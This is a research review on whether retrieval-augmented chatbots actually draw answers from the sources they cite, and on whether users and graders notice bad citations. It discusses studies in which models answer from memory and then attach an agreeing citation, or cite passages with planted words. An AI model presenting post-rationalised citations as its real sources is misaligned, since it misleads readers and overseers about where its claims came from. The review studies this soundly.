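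*p*(*y*) = softmax[(1 + α) × score(*y* with document) − α × score(*y* without document)].

Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The setting α controls the strength of the adjustment, and zero gives the ordinary answer. In terms of probabilities, the new value for each word is proportional to

*p*(with) × [*p*(with) / *p*(without)]^α.

Their main example uses a document that lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022. A model with older training data still answered "Two" when asked how many the country had won. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the only possible words are "Two" and "Three", and α is 1:

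| Word | Without document | With document | Adjusted value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.9) = 0.4 | 20% |
| Three | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.1) = 1.6 | 80% |

The document raised the probability of "Three" from 10% to 40%, which was not enough to change the answer. The adjustment makes "Three" the most likely answer by a clear margin. With α at 0.5, its probability would be 62%.

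On altered passages like those of Longpre and colleagues, the method raised the score of LLaMA-30B, an early open model, from 9.6% to 37.7%. The test counted the passage's false answer as correct, so the model repeated nearly four times as many falsehoods with the method. The formula does not account for whether the document is reliable, so the method would also boost "Four" if a page wrongly credited Argentina with a fourth title.

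Context-aware decoding can correct a model that gives documents too little weight, but it makes a model that already weighs them properly count the same evidence twice. Suppose a model has read the forum post and correctly raised its probability for Y from 10% to 25%. With α at 1, context-aware decoding raises it again to 50%, the probability Bayes' rule would give if a second, independent post had said the same thing. Later versions are meant to limit the side effects. For example, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to prevent harm when the document adds nothing useful.

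Wu and colleagues tested a method that can favour either the document or the model's memory. They had the model answer with and without the document, and kept the answer with the higher confidence. Confidence tends to be very high whenever a model has a document, so they compared each answer's confidence with that of other answers produced the same way, with or without a document. The method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a wrong document fell by about two-thirds. Errors from relying on a wrong memory became four times as common but were still the rarer kind. The test contained far more false documents than a normal collection would. Where nearly all the documents are right, the extra errors from memory could outweigh the gain.

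## Whether the cited source produced the answer

A support check compares a claim with the passage cited for it. If a model recalls something true and then cites a passage that agrees, the citation passes. A more accurate checker would pass it too, because a post-rationalised citation differs from a faithful one only in how the model arrived at the claim. Yu, Xing and colleagues point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) that document collections often contain pages that were also in the model's training data, so memory and passage will often agree.

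A system that writes an answer first and looks for sources afterwards post-rationalises by design. When a chatbot reads passages and cites them as it writes, researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it is also post-rationalising. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or reach it some other way. If someone adds irrelevant text to the context, the citation should stay where it was.

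### Planting words in an irrelevant passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the condition about irrelevant text on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. This time the model cited the Nixon passage as well.

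It did this in 12% of cases when the planted passage came from an unrelated question, 57% when the model had rated the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the passage for something else. These percentages exclude about a third of cases, in which the original wording didn't reappear in the new answer. With those cases included, the figures are 9%, 39% and 35%. Command R+ also cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add a bad citation without dropping a good one.

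Khan and Bhuyan ran a stricter version on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They gave it five passages per question and required exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the wrong passage only by dropping its original citation. They took the four consecutive words with the most characters from a cited sentence and added them to a passage the model hadn't cited.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentions neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer and cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still in its context.

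Some planted passages might have earned a citation anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract a control:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | words not added).

In the main version of the test, the control is zero by design, because without the added words the context is identical to the original one, and the researchers had chosen a passage the model didn't cite there. The control matters much more for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. After planting, 79% to 90% of those passages appeared somewhere in the new answer's citations, but without planting the figure was 100%, so the high rate is not evidence that planting caused the citations.

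The main test covered the original model and three search agents that other teams had trained from it with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers:

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
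| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The training brought no detectable improvement. The experiment would probably have picked up a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller benefit remains possible. R-Search did slightly worse than the original model on all four sets, though the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. These results aren't very surprising, because the training didn't reward citing the right passage. The agents had learned to search but couldn't do so during the test, so the results cover only how they cite passages they are given.

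The Wikipedia test measures how often four planted words attract a citation. Ordinary passages contain no planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan go too far when they summarise the results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. In the Joker example, the model may have read the answer in the Ledger article both times and then chosen its citation by matching words, or it may have remembered the answer both times. The moved citation is wrong either way, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

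Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a reading more favourable to the model. The planted words are in the passage, so a model instructed to use only the passages might cite it for that reason. They haven't checked by hand how often this explanation fits. When Wallat and colleagues gave Command R+ only the planted passage, it reproduced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, so the added words are sometimes enough to prompt the answer.

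### Changing the fact in the passage

Abbas and colleagues tested the other condition, that an answer should change when the fact in its source changes. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory. They discarded cases in which the new answer contained neither number.

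When the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B gave its release date as June 29, 1967, so by this test it took the year from the passages. When asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the same model dated the film to 1977 and cited three of the passages, although they now gave the year as 1952.

The researchers put 800 questions to each of six models. (The number in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.)

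| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Readers therefore can't tell the two kinds of claim apart by whether they have a citation. For both kinds, the smallest model rarely cited anything, and the next smallest did so only about half the time.

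The share of claims from memory depends heavily on how far the researchers moved the year:

| Size of the change | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used in the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Other details of the method also affect the results. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the 7B model's figure from 5.4% to 12.6%. The model's figure was 18.7% in an early version of the experiment, where the researchers altered the text of the passages but forgot to change the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year.

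The effect of distance points to a weakness in the test. A model that reads a passage dating the iPhone to 1967 and answers 2007 has rightly rejected a false passage, but the test counts this as answering from memory. The same model might have relied on the passage if it had been correct. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to earlier methods that depend on contradictory passages. The test is fairest when the change is smallest, because a date that is off by three years gives a model less reason to doubt the passage.

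Answers that follow the altered passage raise a similar problem. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet it still switched to the false number in 191 of those. The switch shows that the model followed the passage over its memory when the two disagreed, but not that it needed the passage when they agreed. When the passage was correct, either memory or the passage would have been enough for the answer, so there may be no single source to find.

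### When the model objects

In 25.7% of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the altered number and the one from its training, and added that the source looked wrong, a response the test hadn't allowed for. The other five models did this six times in total. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the 14B model answered 2029, the year given in the passages, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error.

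The researchers count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's share of claims from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither figure shows that these answers report the source and warn that it may be wrong, which is about the best a reader could hope for. The warnings were less common when the year was changed only slightly, at 7.9% of records, as one would expect if the model was noticing the errors.

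These answers also account for most of the disagreement between the test and human judges. Three graduate students each classified 120 of the 14B model's answers without seeing the test's classifications. Individually, they agreed with the test 77% to 82% of the time, and their majority vote agreed with it 83% of the time. They agreed with one another 75% to 81% of the time. In 18 of the 20 cases where the majority disagreed with the test, the test had labeled the answer "passages" and the students had labeled it "memory". In 15 of those, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it.

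### Detecting answers from memory

A deployed chatbot can't alter its sources and answer every question twice. Abbas and colleagues compared ten quicker methods on the same claims. They scored each method by the probability that it would rate a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| What the method measures | Average score |
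|---|---|
| Whether any passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| How the claim's probability depends on particular passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| How the passages change the model's predictions across the sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| How the passages change its predictions at the number in question | 0.79 |

The support checkers, small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another, did no better than chance, even though the mismatch was plain. The cited passage contained the claimed number for none of the 35 claims Qwen2.5-7B made from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims it took from the passages. A program that compared the numbers would have caught all 35. Abbas and colleagues explain the checkers' failure by the argument at the start of this section, that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees. That can't be what happened in their experiment, because the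 checkers were reading the altered passages.

The argument still holds for ordinary use, where nobody has altered the passage and it agrees with the model's memory. In that case, no support checker, even one that handles numbers well, can detect whether the answer came from the passage or from memory.

The best detector has a different limitation, which is that it responds more to whether the model already knew a claim than to whether the claim came from memory. When the researchers looked only at claims the model already knew, the detector's score fell from 0.78 to 0.65. Prior knowledge is still a useful clue. Among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could have made without any passages, 13.2% came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the rest, but most of the claims it could have made unaided still followed the passages.

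Yu and colleagues made a similar measurement in nine models of up to 32 billion parameters, comparing each model's internal state with and without a document. They could tell fairly well whether the document was likely to have been in the training data, scoring 0.71 to 0.95 on the same scale. They note that this shows only that the model may have been able to answer from memory.

Whether a detector is worth using also depends on the cost of its mistakes. Suppose a wrong flag on a sound citation costs 1 and a missed claim from memory costs *c*. If a share *p* of the flags are right, the average gain per flag is

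*p* × *c* − (1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *c*) − 1,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). When the two mistakes cost the same, more than half the flags have to be right. The best result on any model was 45%, so flagging did more harm than good. If a miss costs three times as much as a false flag, 25% is enough, and flagging could have cut the total cost on Qwen2.5-14B by about a third. A hospital might accept those terms, since a false flag only sends someone to check a sound citation. For most users it would mean a lot of needless warnings.

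### What happens inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that decide whether to add a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, and gave it either a document with the answer or one about something else. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and watched whether the model became more inclined to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

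Much of the citation decision depended on the name "Uganda", which appeared in both the relevant document and the question. Copying the model's internal state at that word in the question from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both. The state at the answer ("Kampala") mattered less than the researchers expected. They conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names, and that it may select what to cite in parallel with working out the answer.

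Name-matching would help explain why a few planted words can attract a citation. Strengthening the relevant parts of the model by 20% also brought back more than 90% of missing citations while barely changing the answers. But the researchers didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how separate answering and citing are. Their irrelevant documents also lacked both the name and the answer. A document about Uganda that never mentions its capital would have better tested whether the name alone is enough to attract a citation.

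Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, found signs that models keep track of where an answer came from. They asked four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters a factual question, then asked whether the answer had come from the supplied document or from the model's own knowledge. A model stores internal values for each word it reads or writes and uses them later. Deleting or replacing the document's stored values after the model had answered never changed which source it reported.

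Replacing the stored values for the question and answer always changed which source the model reported. Suppose a model answers "Paris" in two runs, one with a document naming Paris as the capital of France and one with a sentence about snow. Normally it reports "document" in the first run and "knowledge" in the second. When the researchers copied the values for the question and answer from the first run into the second, the model reported "document", even though the only document it had was about snow.

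So the models had stored something about the source while answering, and they used it later. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that citing has nothing to do with answering, though an explicit question about the source may work differently from a citation in running text. The models may also have stored only that a relevant document was present, not that they had used it. Because Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model first gave the expected report, their results don't show how far a user could trust such reports in general.

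### Evidence from larger models

The 2026 planting and substitution tests and the study of citations in Llama all used open models with at most about 15 billion parameters. Command R+ is much larger but dates from 2024. The planting and substitution tests need only the text of a chatbot's answers, so anyone could run them on a current commercial chatbot through a developer interface, but none of these studies did.

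Extrapolating from the smaller models is risky. Within the Qwen family, larger models answered from memory more often. But in the tests by Jeripity Venkata, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted nearly every false sentence presented on its own. They resisted more often once they had given their own answer, especially on well-known subjects. A substitution test could make these models look almost free of the problem or badly affected, depending on its setup.

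Search agents built on large models rely on memory to decide what to look for. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined agents on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions meant to require web browsing. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly at least once in four attempts. In a version with a fixed document collection, more than half of the agents' searches started from something that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. When a search returned evidence for the answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

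Another result complicates the view that this is post-rationalisation on a large scale. When the researchers removed every document that supported the right answers, the agents' average score fell to 6.2%, below the 26.1% they scored without a search tool. Agents that just repeated what they remembered and attached a link would have kept most of their correct answers. These agents evidently gave up many correct guesses when they couldn't confirm them. If an agent checks a guess from memory and would have dropped it without support, the page did affect the answer.

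A model can also choose its sources from memory. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of financial research, 26.7% of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on websites that hadn't come up in its searches. Models that did this tended to go straight to standard sources such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's site. The figures in the answer may still come from the page, but addresses recalled from memory failed to load more often than those found by search.

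When several pages support a claim, which one a chatbot cites can depend on things unrelated to the evidence. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, searched GPT-5.4's search results for pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair in two ways, as continuous prose and with headings and lists, and had the model write the answer again. The structured version received about half a citation more per answer, while the total number of citations didn't rise. Even with nothing changed, running the model again altered whether it cited the page at all in 15% of cases. The study measured which page the model cited, so it can't show which one the model used to write the answer.

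A page can also matter without being a natural source to cite. For example, a page that contains none of the answer can be essential because it suggests what to search for next. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removed each document a search agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the search. It counted a document as important if removing it made the answer worse, made the next search less successful or forced the agent to take more steps. Across 23,322 cases, importance measured this way had almost no correlation (−0.026) with a standard measure of how useful the document was.

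### Whether readers should care

A reader who checks a citation loses little if the model answered from memory, as long as the claim is true and the cited passage supports it. A doctor, too, may know a dose by heart and look up a reference only for the patient's notes, and nobody would call the reference dishonest. Agreement between the model's memory and the page may even be slightly better evidence than the page alone, unless the model learned the fact from that page.

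Wallat and colleagues argue that faithful citations would let users judge an answer by the credibility of its sources. But if a credible source supports a claim, that is evidence for the claim however the model arrived at it. Their argument is stronger for the many readers who never open the link. Those readers are trusting that the support exists, and they have more reason to do so if the model took the claim from the page than if it searched for a similar passage afterwards.

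Whether the model took its answer from the cited source matters more when the sources disagree. Suppose the grant chatbot has both the old guide, which requires 24 months, and the new one, which requires 18. If the model produces 24 months from memory and then searches for a matching passage, it will find the old guide and cite it. The citation will pass a support check, and a reader who opens the guide will find the rule there, but nothing in the answer will show that the new guide contradicts it. A model that worked from the documents could still use the wrong guide, but it would have had both figures to compare.

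Deleting the old guide may not help, because the chatbot can still produce the old rule from memory and cite the new guide for it. Qwen2.5-7B made a similar error when it dated a film to 1977 but cited passages that gave the year as 1952.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should either leave claims from memory uncited or list "model memory" as their source. That would suit a general chatbot if it could apply the label accurately, which current detectors can't do. It would not suit a chatbot that must answer only from cited sources, since that chatbot shouldn't make claims from memory. But that rule can be enforced only where memory and sources differ. When they agree, a chatbot can answer entirely from memory and produce the text and citations the rule requires.

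## Whether users notice

A citation protects readers only if they check the source and recognise the problem. In the grant example, the charity might have to notice that the cited guide doesn't mention the waiver, that a rule cited accurately from an old guide no longer applies, or that the chatbot calculated the figure of 22 months and 22 days itself.

Someone can be good at one of these and poor at another. A careful reader with the guide open will catch the invented waiver even if they know nothing about grants, but they may well think the old guide confirms the old rule.

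Citations fail often enough that it matters whether users notice. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) mentions a test in which about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support. Two of the larger experiments on citations measure how much people say they trust an answer, which is only indirect evidence of what they noticed.

### Random citations

In March 2024, for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any topic. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some citations were "valid" and others were random. Software found the valid ones by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer, so they were relevant but might not support it. The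 random ones came from other participants' questions. Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over it.

Trust averaged 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjustment for demographics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones, or about 0.13 above no citations. The paper's abstract says that citations raised trust even when they were random, but with roughly 870 ratings in one group and 1,064 in the other, a gap of 0.13 could easily be due to chance.

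The analysis also treats one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people. Some people give everything high marks, so the results are less certain than they look. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the standard errors would nearly double. The gain from valid citations would still be statistically significant, but the difference between valid and random citations would not.

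Participants hovered over a citation, which counted as checking it, in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. That is so few that noticing random citations can't explain much of the lower trust in them. Trust in the random-citation answers that people checked averaged 7.55, roughly 0.7 points below the average for valid citations. If people checked about one in ten random-citation answers, those checked answers would account for less than 0.1 of the 0.27-point difference in trust between random and valid citations.

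Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues describe this as a decrease in trust when people checked, but participants chose when to check, so the experiment can't show that checking lowers trust. Someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source. The researchers' own theory predicts this, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier, whose work suggests that trusting someone involves monitoring them less. Their statistical model also uses trust to predict checking, not the reverse. A poor answer could also cause both the doubt and the check.

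Each answer got only one rating, so there is no earlier rating for comparison. Ratings of the three answers after a check didn't fall significantly, even when the participant had just seen a random address. To find out how checking affects trust, an experimenter would have to choose at random who checks.

### One bad reference among several

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment that spring, with 4,927 people chosen to resemble the US adult population. Participants rated answers from Google's AI search feature to nine set questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The trust score was the average of five ratings on a seven-point scale, for how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy an answer seemed.

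Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points. Among people who saw references, answers with an invalid one scored 0.02 points lower than answers with only valid ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. People were also about as willing to share the answers with an invalid reference with a friend. Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust whether or not they are valid, though a drop of about 0.05 points, around half the gain from adding references, is still within the margin of error.

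Two of Google's answers contained mistakes of their own. One, about how governments fight inflation, listed higher public spending and lower tax rates, which are ways to fight deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", a title that would have revealed the mistake to anyone who read it. References still raised average trust in this answer. Li and Aral had no corrected version for comparison, so the result doesn't show how many people noticed the mistake.

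Participants did react when they could see on the page which claims were weak. Another group saw answers with coloured highlighting, where green meant Google had found similar content and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower than those with both colours. People may be willing to distrust a claim if they can see that it is doubtful without clicking on anything.

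### Why the two experiments differ

| | Ding and colleagues | Li and Aral |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Participants' own | Nine set questions |
| Bad citations | All citations in an answer | One reference in an answer |
| What was wrong with them | Irrelevant pages | Broken links in five answers, irrelevant pages in two |
| How to find out | Hover over the citation | Click the link |
| Comparison | Between different people | Between answers rated by the same person |
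| Effect of bad citations on trust | −0.27 on a 10-point scale | −0.02 on a 7-point scale, not significant |

Bad citations were much easier to notice in Ding and colleagues' study than in Li and Aral's experiment. A person who asks about the Moon and sees the address of a cookery site can tell something is wrong without leaving the page. Li and Aral used broken links, which look like any other link until someone clicks them, and the answer's other references were still good.

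Participants in the random-citation group also got bad citations on all ten answers, so any suspicion could build up, whereas Li and Aral's participants saw a mixture of good and bad citations. If a broken link made someone suspicious of every answer, their ratings would fall for answers with good and bad citations alike, and the gap between the two would shrink. Li and Aral checked whether people whose first answer had an invalid reference gave lower ratings overall, and found no significant effect.

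The results may not conflict. Li and Aral's estimate for the two answers with irrelevant pages, the closest match to random citations, is too imprecise to rule out a drop larger than the whole benefit of having references. The difference Ding and colleagues found could also be partly due to chance, given how they treated repeated ratings. Both experiments give stronger evidence that citations raise trust than that people can tell good citations from bad ones.

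### How often people open a source

A more visible display might encourage people to check. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested this in an experiment published in January 2026. They had 372 people write a short essay on a policy question with help from a chatbot that searched the web. The chatbot's sources appeared in one of four ways:

- in a list that participants had to expand
- on cards that popped up when they hovered over a citation
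- at the end of each answer
- in a sidebar next to the text each source supported

How the chatbot displayed its sources made no significant difference to users' trust, their confidence or how transparent the chatbot seemed. However, participants with the sidebar hovered over source cards 33 times on average, compared with five times for those with the expandable list. People in all groups rarely opened a source, with fewer than one click per round of conversation.

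Participants had to cite at least four different sources. Those with pop-up cards opened sources 1.2 times on average, those with sources at the end 2.2 times, and those with the sidebar 2.6 times. Many must therefore have cited pages they had seen only as a title and a snippet. The experiment doesn't show whether a better display helps people catch bad citations, because He and Liu didn't plant any.

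When the chatbot gave many citations, essays written with the sidebar scored higher for critical thinking than those written with the expandable list. An AI model scored the essays on the quality of their arguments, which can be good even if the writer never checked a source.

Outside experiments, people seem to open cited links even less. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in the overview. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview.

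The true rate of clicks on cited sources may be somewhat higher. The researchers counted only the first three links in each overview, and they collected the overviews in April, by which time some may have cited different pages. The figure also covers search pages, and people may behave differently with a chatbot. But some people who clicked may have wanted to read more rather than check anything.

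Readers who rarely open cited sources aren't necessarily careless, since few people need to verify a film's running time. But if readers open a source in only one visit in a hundred, most unsupported claims will get past them, however good they are at spotting such claims.

### Catching errors with the evidence open

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether people recognise unsupported claims. The 162 participants saw answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, and decided whether each answer matched the article. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but the wrong answer gave a 35% rise in breeding success.

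Participants given the full article were right 85.7% of the time, compared with 83.1% for those given the three passages that best matched the answer and 80.8% for those given an AI model's explanation. These differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, but it sometimes produced objections to the wrong ones.

Those similar totals hide a large difference in how many errors people caught. Let *b* be the share of wrong answers that people accepted. With 30% of answers wrong,

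accuracy − acceptance = 0.3(1 − *b*) − 0.3*b* = 0.3 − 0.6*b*,

because the correct answers that people accepted count equally towards both and cancel out. People with the full article accepted 71.5% of all answers, so 0.857 − 0.715 = 0.3 − 0.6*b*, and *b* is about 26%. They therefore caught about 74% of the errors. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| Evidence | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Average time per correct judgment |
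|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 74% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 84% | 81% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 98% | 40% | 25 seconds |

People given the AI explanation missed most of the errors but were as confident in their judgments as everyone else. People given passages did about as well as those given the full article, and took less time. But they rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the passages sometimes left out information they needed.

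The comparison depends on how often the AI is wrong. If these rates stayed the same and only 10% of answers were wrong, people with the explanation would be right 92% of the time and people with passages 84%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would be right 90% of the time, so the explanation would look good mainly because it led people to accept answers.

These figures probably overstate how often people notice mistakes in ordinary use. The researchers excluded participants who hardly looked at the evidence, and the rest knew they were supposed to find mistakes. The participants came from the general public, and professionals who know the subject might do better.

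In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources help people avoid false answers. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot, some right and some wrong. When answers came with clickable sources, people relied more on the right ones and less on the wrong ones. Explanations made people rely more on both, although contradictions within an explanation made them less likely to accept a wrong answer. Sources can help people avoid a false answer only if they contain something that reveals the error.

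*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot study with six people. After opening a source, participants accepted 58% of answers when the source matched and 16% when it was clearly about something else. They opened the source for 70% of answers that began with a phrase like "I'm not sure" and for 30% of the rest.

The pilot's other figures imply that when people didn't open the source, they accepted about 99% of answers with mismatched citations but only 62% of those with matching ones. This is puzzling because they had no obvious way to tell the two apart. The study had so few participants that it is best treated as a reason to run a larger one.

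### Telling sourced claims from inferences

No published experiment appears to test whether users can tell if a chatbot took a claim from a source or inferred it. The closest study is *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), in which 15 ChatGPT users rated the correctness of statements about themselves that the model had labelled "Fact" or "Inference". Because the statements were already labelled, the study can't show whether users would have known the difference without the labels.

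A test would be fairly easy to design. Participants could read the answer to the grant question, with both documents available, and mark which parts came from the guide, the register or neither. The experimenter could also vary whether the inference carried a citation, to see whether people mistake "you will have 22 months and 22 days" for something the funder wrote.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that analyses records of visits to an online shop and shows users how it reached its conclusions. One of its claims is that 31.3% of mobile users in South Africa abandoned their shopping carts. Users who hover over the figure see that 67.3% added an item and 36% reached the checkout, and that the chatbot subtracted the second percentage from the first.

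In two experiments with 90 people each, participants rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. They rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with computer code or no explanation. But the system marked the incorrect claims in red, so people may have just followed the marking. The grant chatbot could show its date calculation in the same way, so that the charity could check the arithmetic separately from the 24-month rule.

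### What trust ratings reveal about reliance

Trust is an attitude towards an answer, while reliance is what someone does with it, such as accepting it or acting on it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who reported more trust in the AI also accepted more of its answers. The correlation was 0.57, which means differences in trust account for about a third of the variation in acceptance. People rated their trust at the end, so some may have trusted the AI more because they had found little wrong with it.

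Other results show a weaker link. Li and Aral report that trust predicts behaviour, but an extra point of trust was associated with only about one second less on the page, and trust explained roughly 0.1% of the variation in time spent. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources made people more confident in their final answers but less likely to rely on wrong answers, so someone who looked only at the confidence ratings might have concluded that sources make people gullible.

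An average rating also doesn't show how many people would act differently. Citations raised trust from 7.7 to about 8.1 in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. That increase could decide whether the charity applies for the grant if it acts only on answers it rates 8 or higher, but not if it acts on any answer it rates above 5. Participants in that experiment had nothing at stake, so their ratings don't show how high a rating they would require before acting.

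A good citation is a reason to believe a claim, so more trust can be justified, but it matters more whether people accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants given either the full article or the passages accepted correct answers about 65 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For those given the AI explanation, the gap was just under 40 points. Yet that group trusted the AI most, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other two groups. A developer who chose between these designs by trust ratings would pick the one that led users to accept the most wrong answers. Using preference votes to rank models could carry a similar risk.

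## Whether raters and automatic graders notice

Developers use people or language models to judge answers when ranking finished chatbots, and to compare answers when training new ones. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that people who collect these comparisons often let raters decide what makes an answer better. If raters overlook bad citations, training does not penalize the chatbot for producing them.

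A grader with a reference answer can check whether a response is true, or at least whether it agrees with whoever wrote the reference. If the grader has the cited passage, it can check whether the passage supports the response. Neither kind of grader can measure provenance, meaning where the response came from, and the support checkers that Abbas and colleagues tested did no better than chance at identifying it.

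### How often trained raters agree

In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), people checked individual facts against the segments cited for them and agreed 86.1% of the time. Liu and colleagues reported 82.2% agreement on a similar task in 2023.

Such percentages can flatter. If nearly every claim has support, two raters who always answer "supported" will agree almost every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

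κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

An automatic judge in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) matched human raters 86.7% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.50. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement.

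Raters tend to disagree about how closely a passage must match a claim to support it. In *SimInter* (2026), a study of simulated users, one rater accepted a claim only if it appeared nearly word for word in the evidence, while two others accepted a paraphrase. For the average claim, 32% of rater pairs split between "supported" and "partially supported". Raters seldom disagreed by more than one step on the scale.

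Raters also find it hard to say what evidence is missing. Two raters in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) gave the same main label to 94.4% of 250 scientific claims. But when both thought the evidence was insufficient, they agreed on the reason only 54.9% of the time.

Claims that need a step of inference seem to be harder still. In *GraphProfiler* (2026), members of the research team judged whether the evidence supported a model's conclusion about someone's personal attributes. Two people agreed 72.0% of the time, and a person and a language model agreed 77.0% of the time. The task differs from checking a plain fact in other ways, so inference may not account for the whole gap between 72% and 86%.

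Raters could disagree about the grant example. Suppose the chatbot writes "You do not qualify" and cites the guide and the register. A rater who wants near-verbatim evidence will mark this down, since neither document states it. A rater who does the subtraction will mark it as fully supported. A hurried rater may see "24 months" in the guide and accept the sentence without checking the dates, and would also accept it if the charity had been registered for 25 months.

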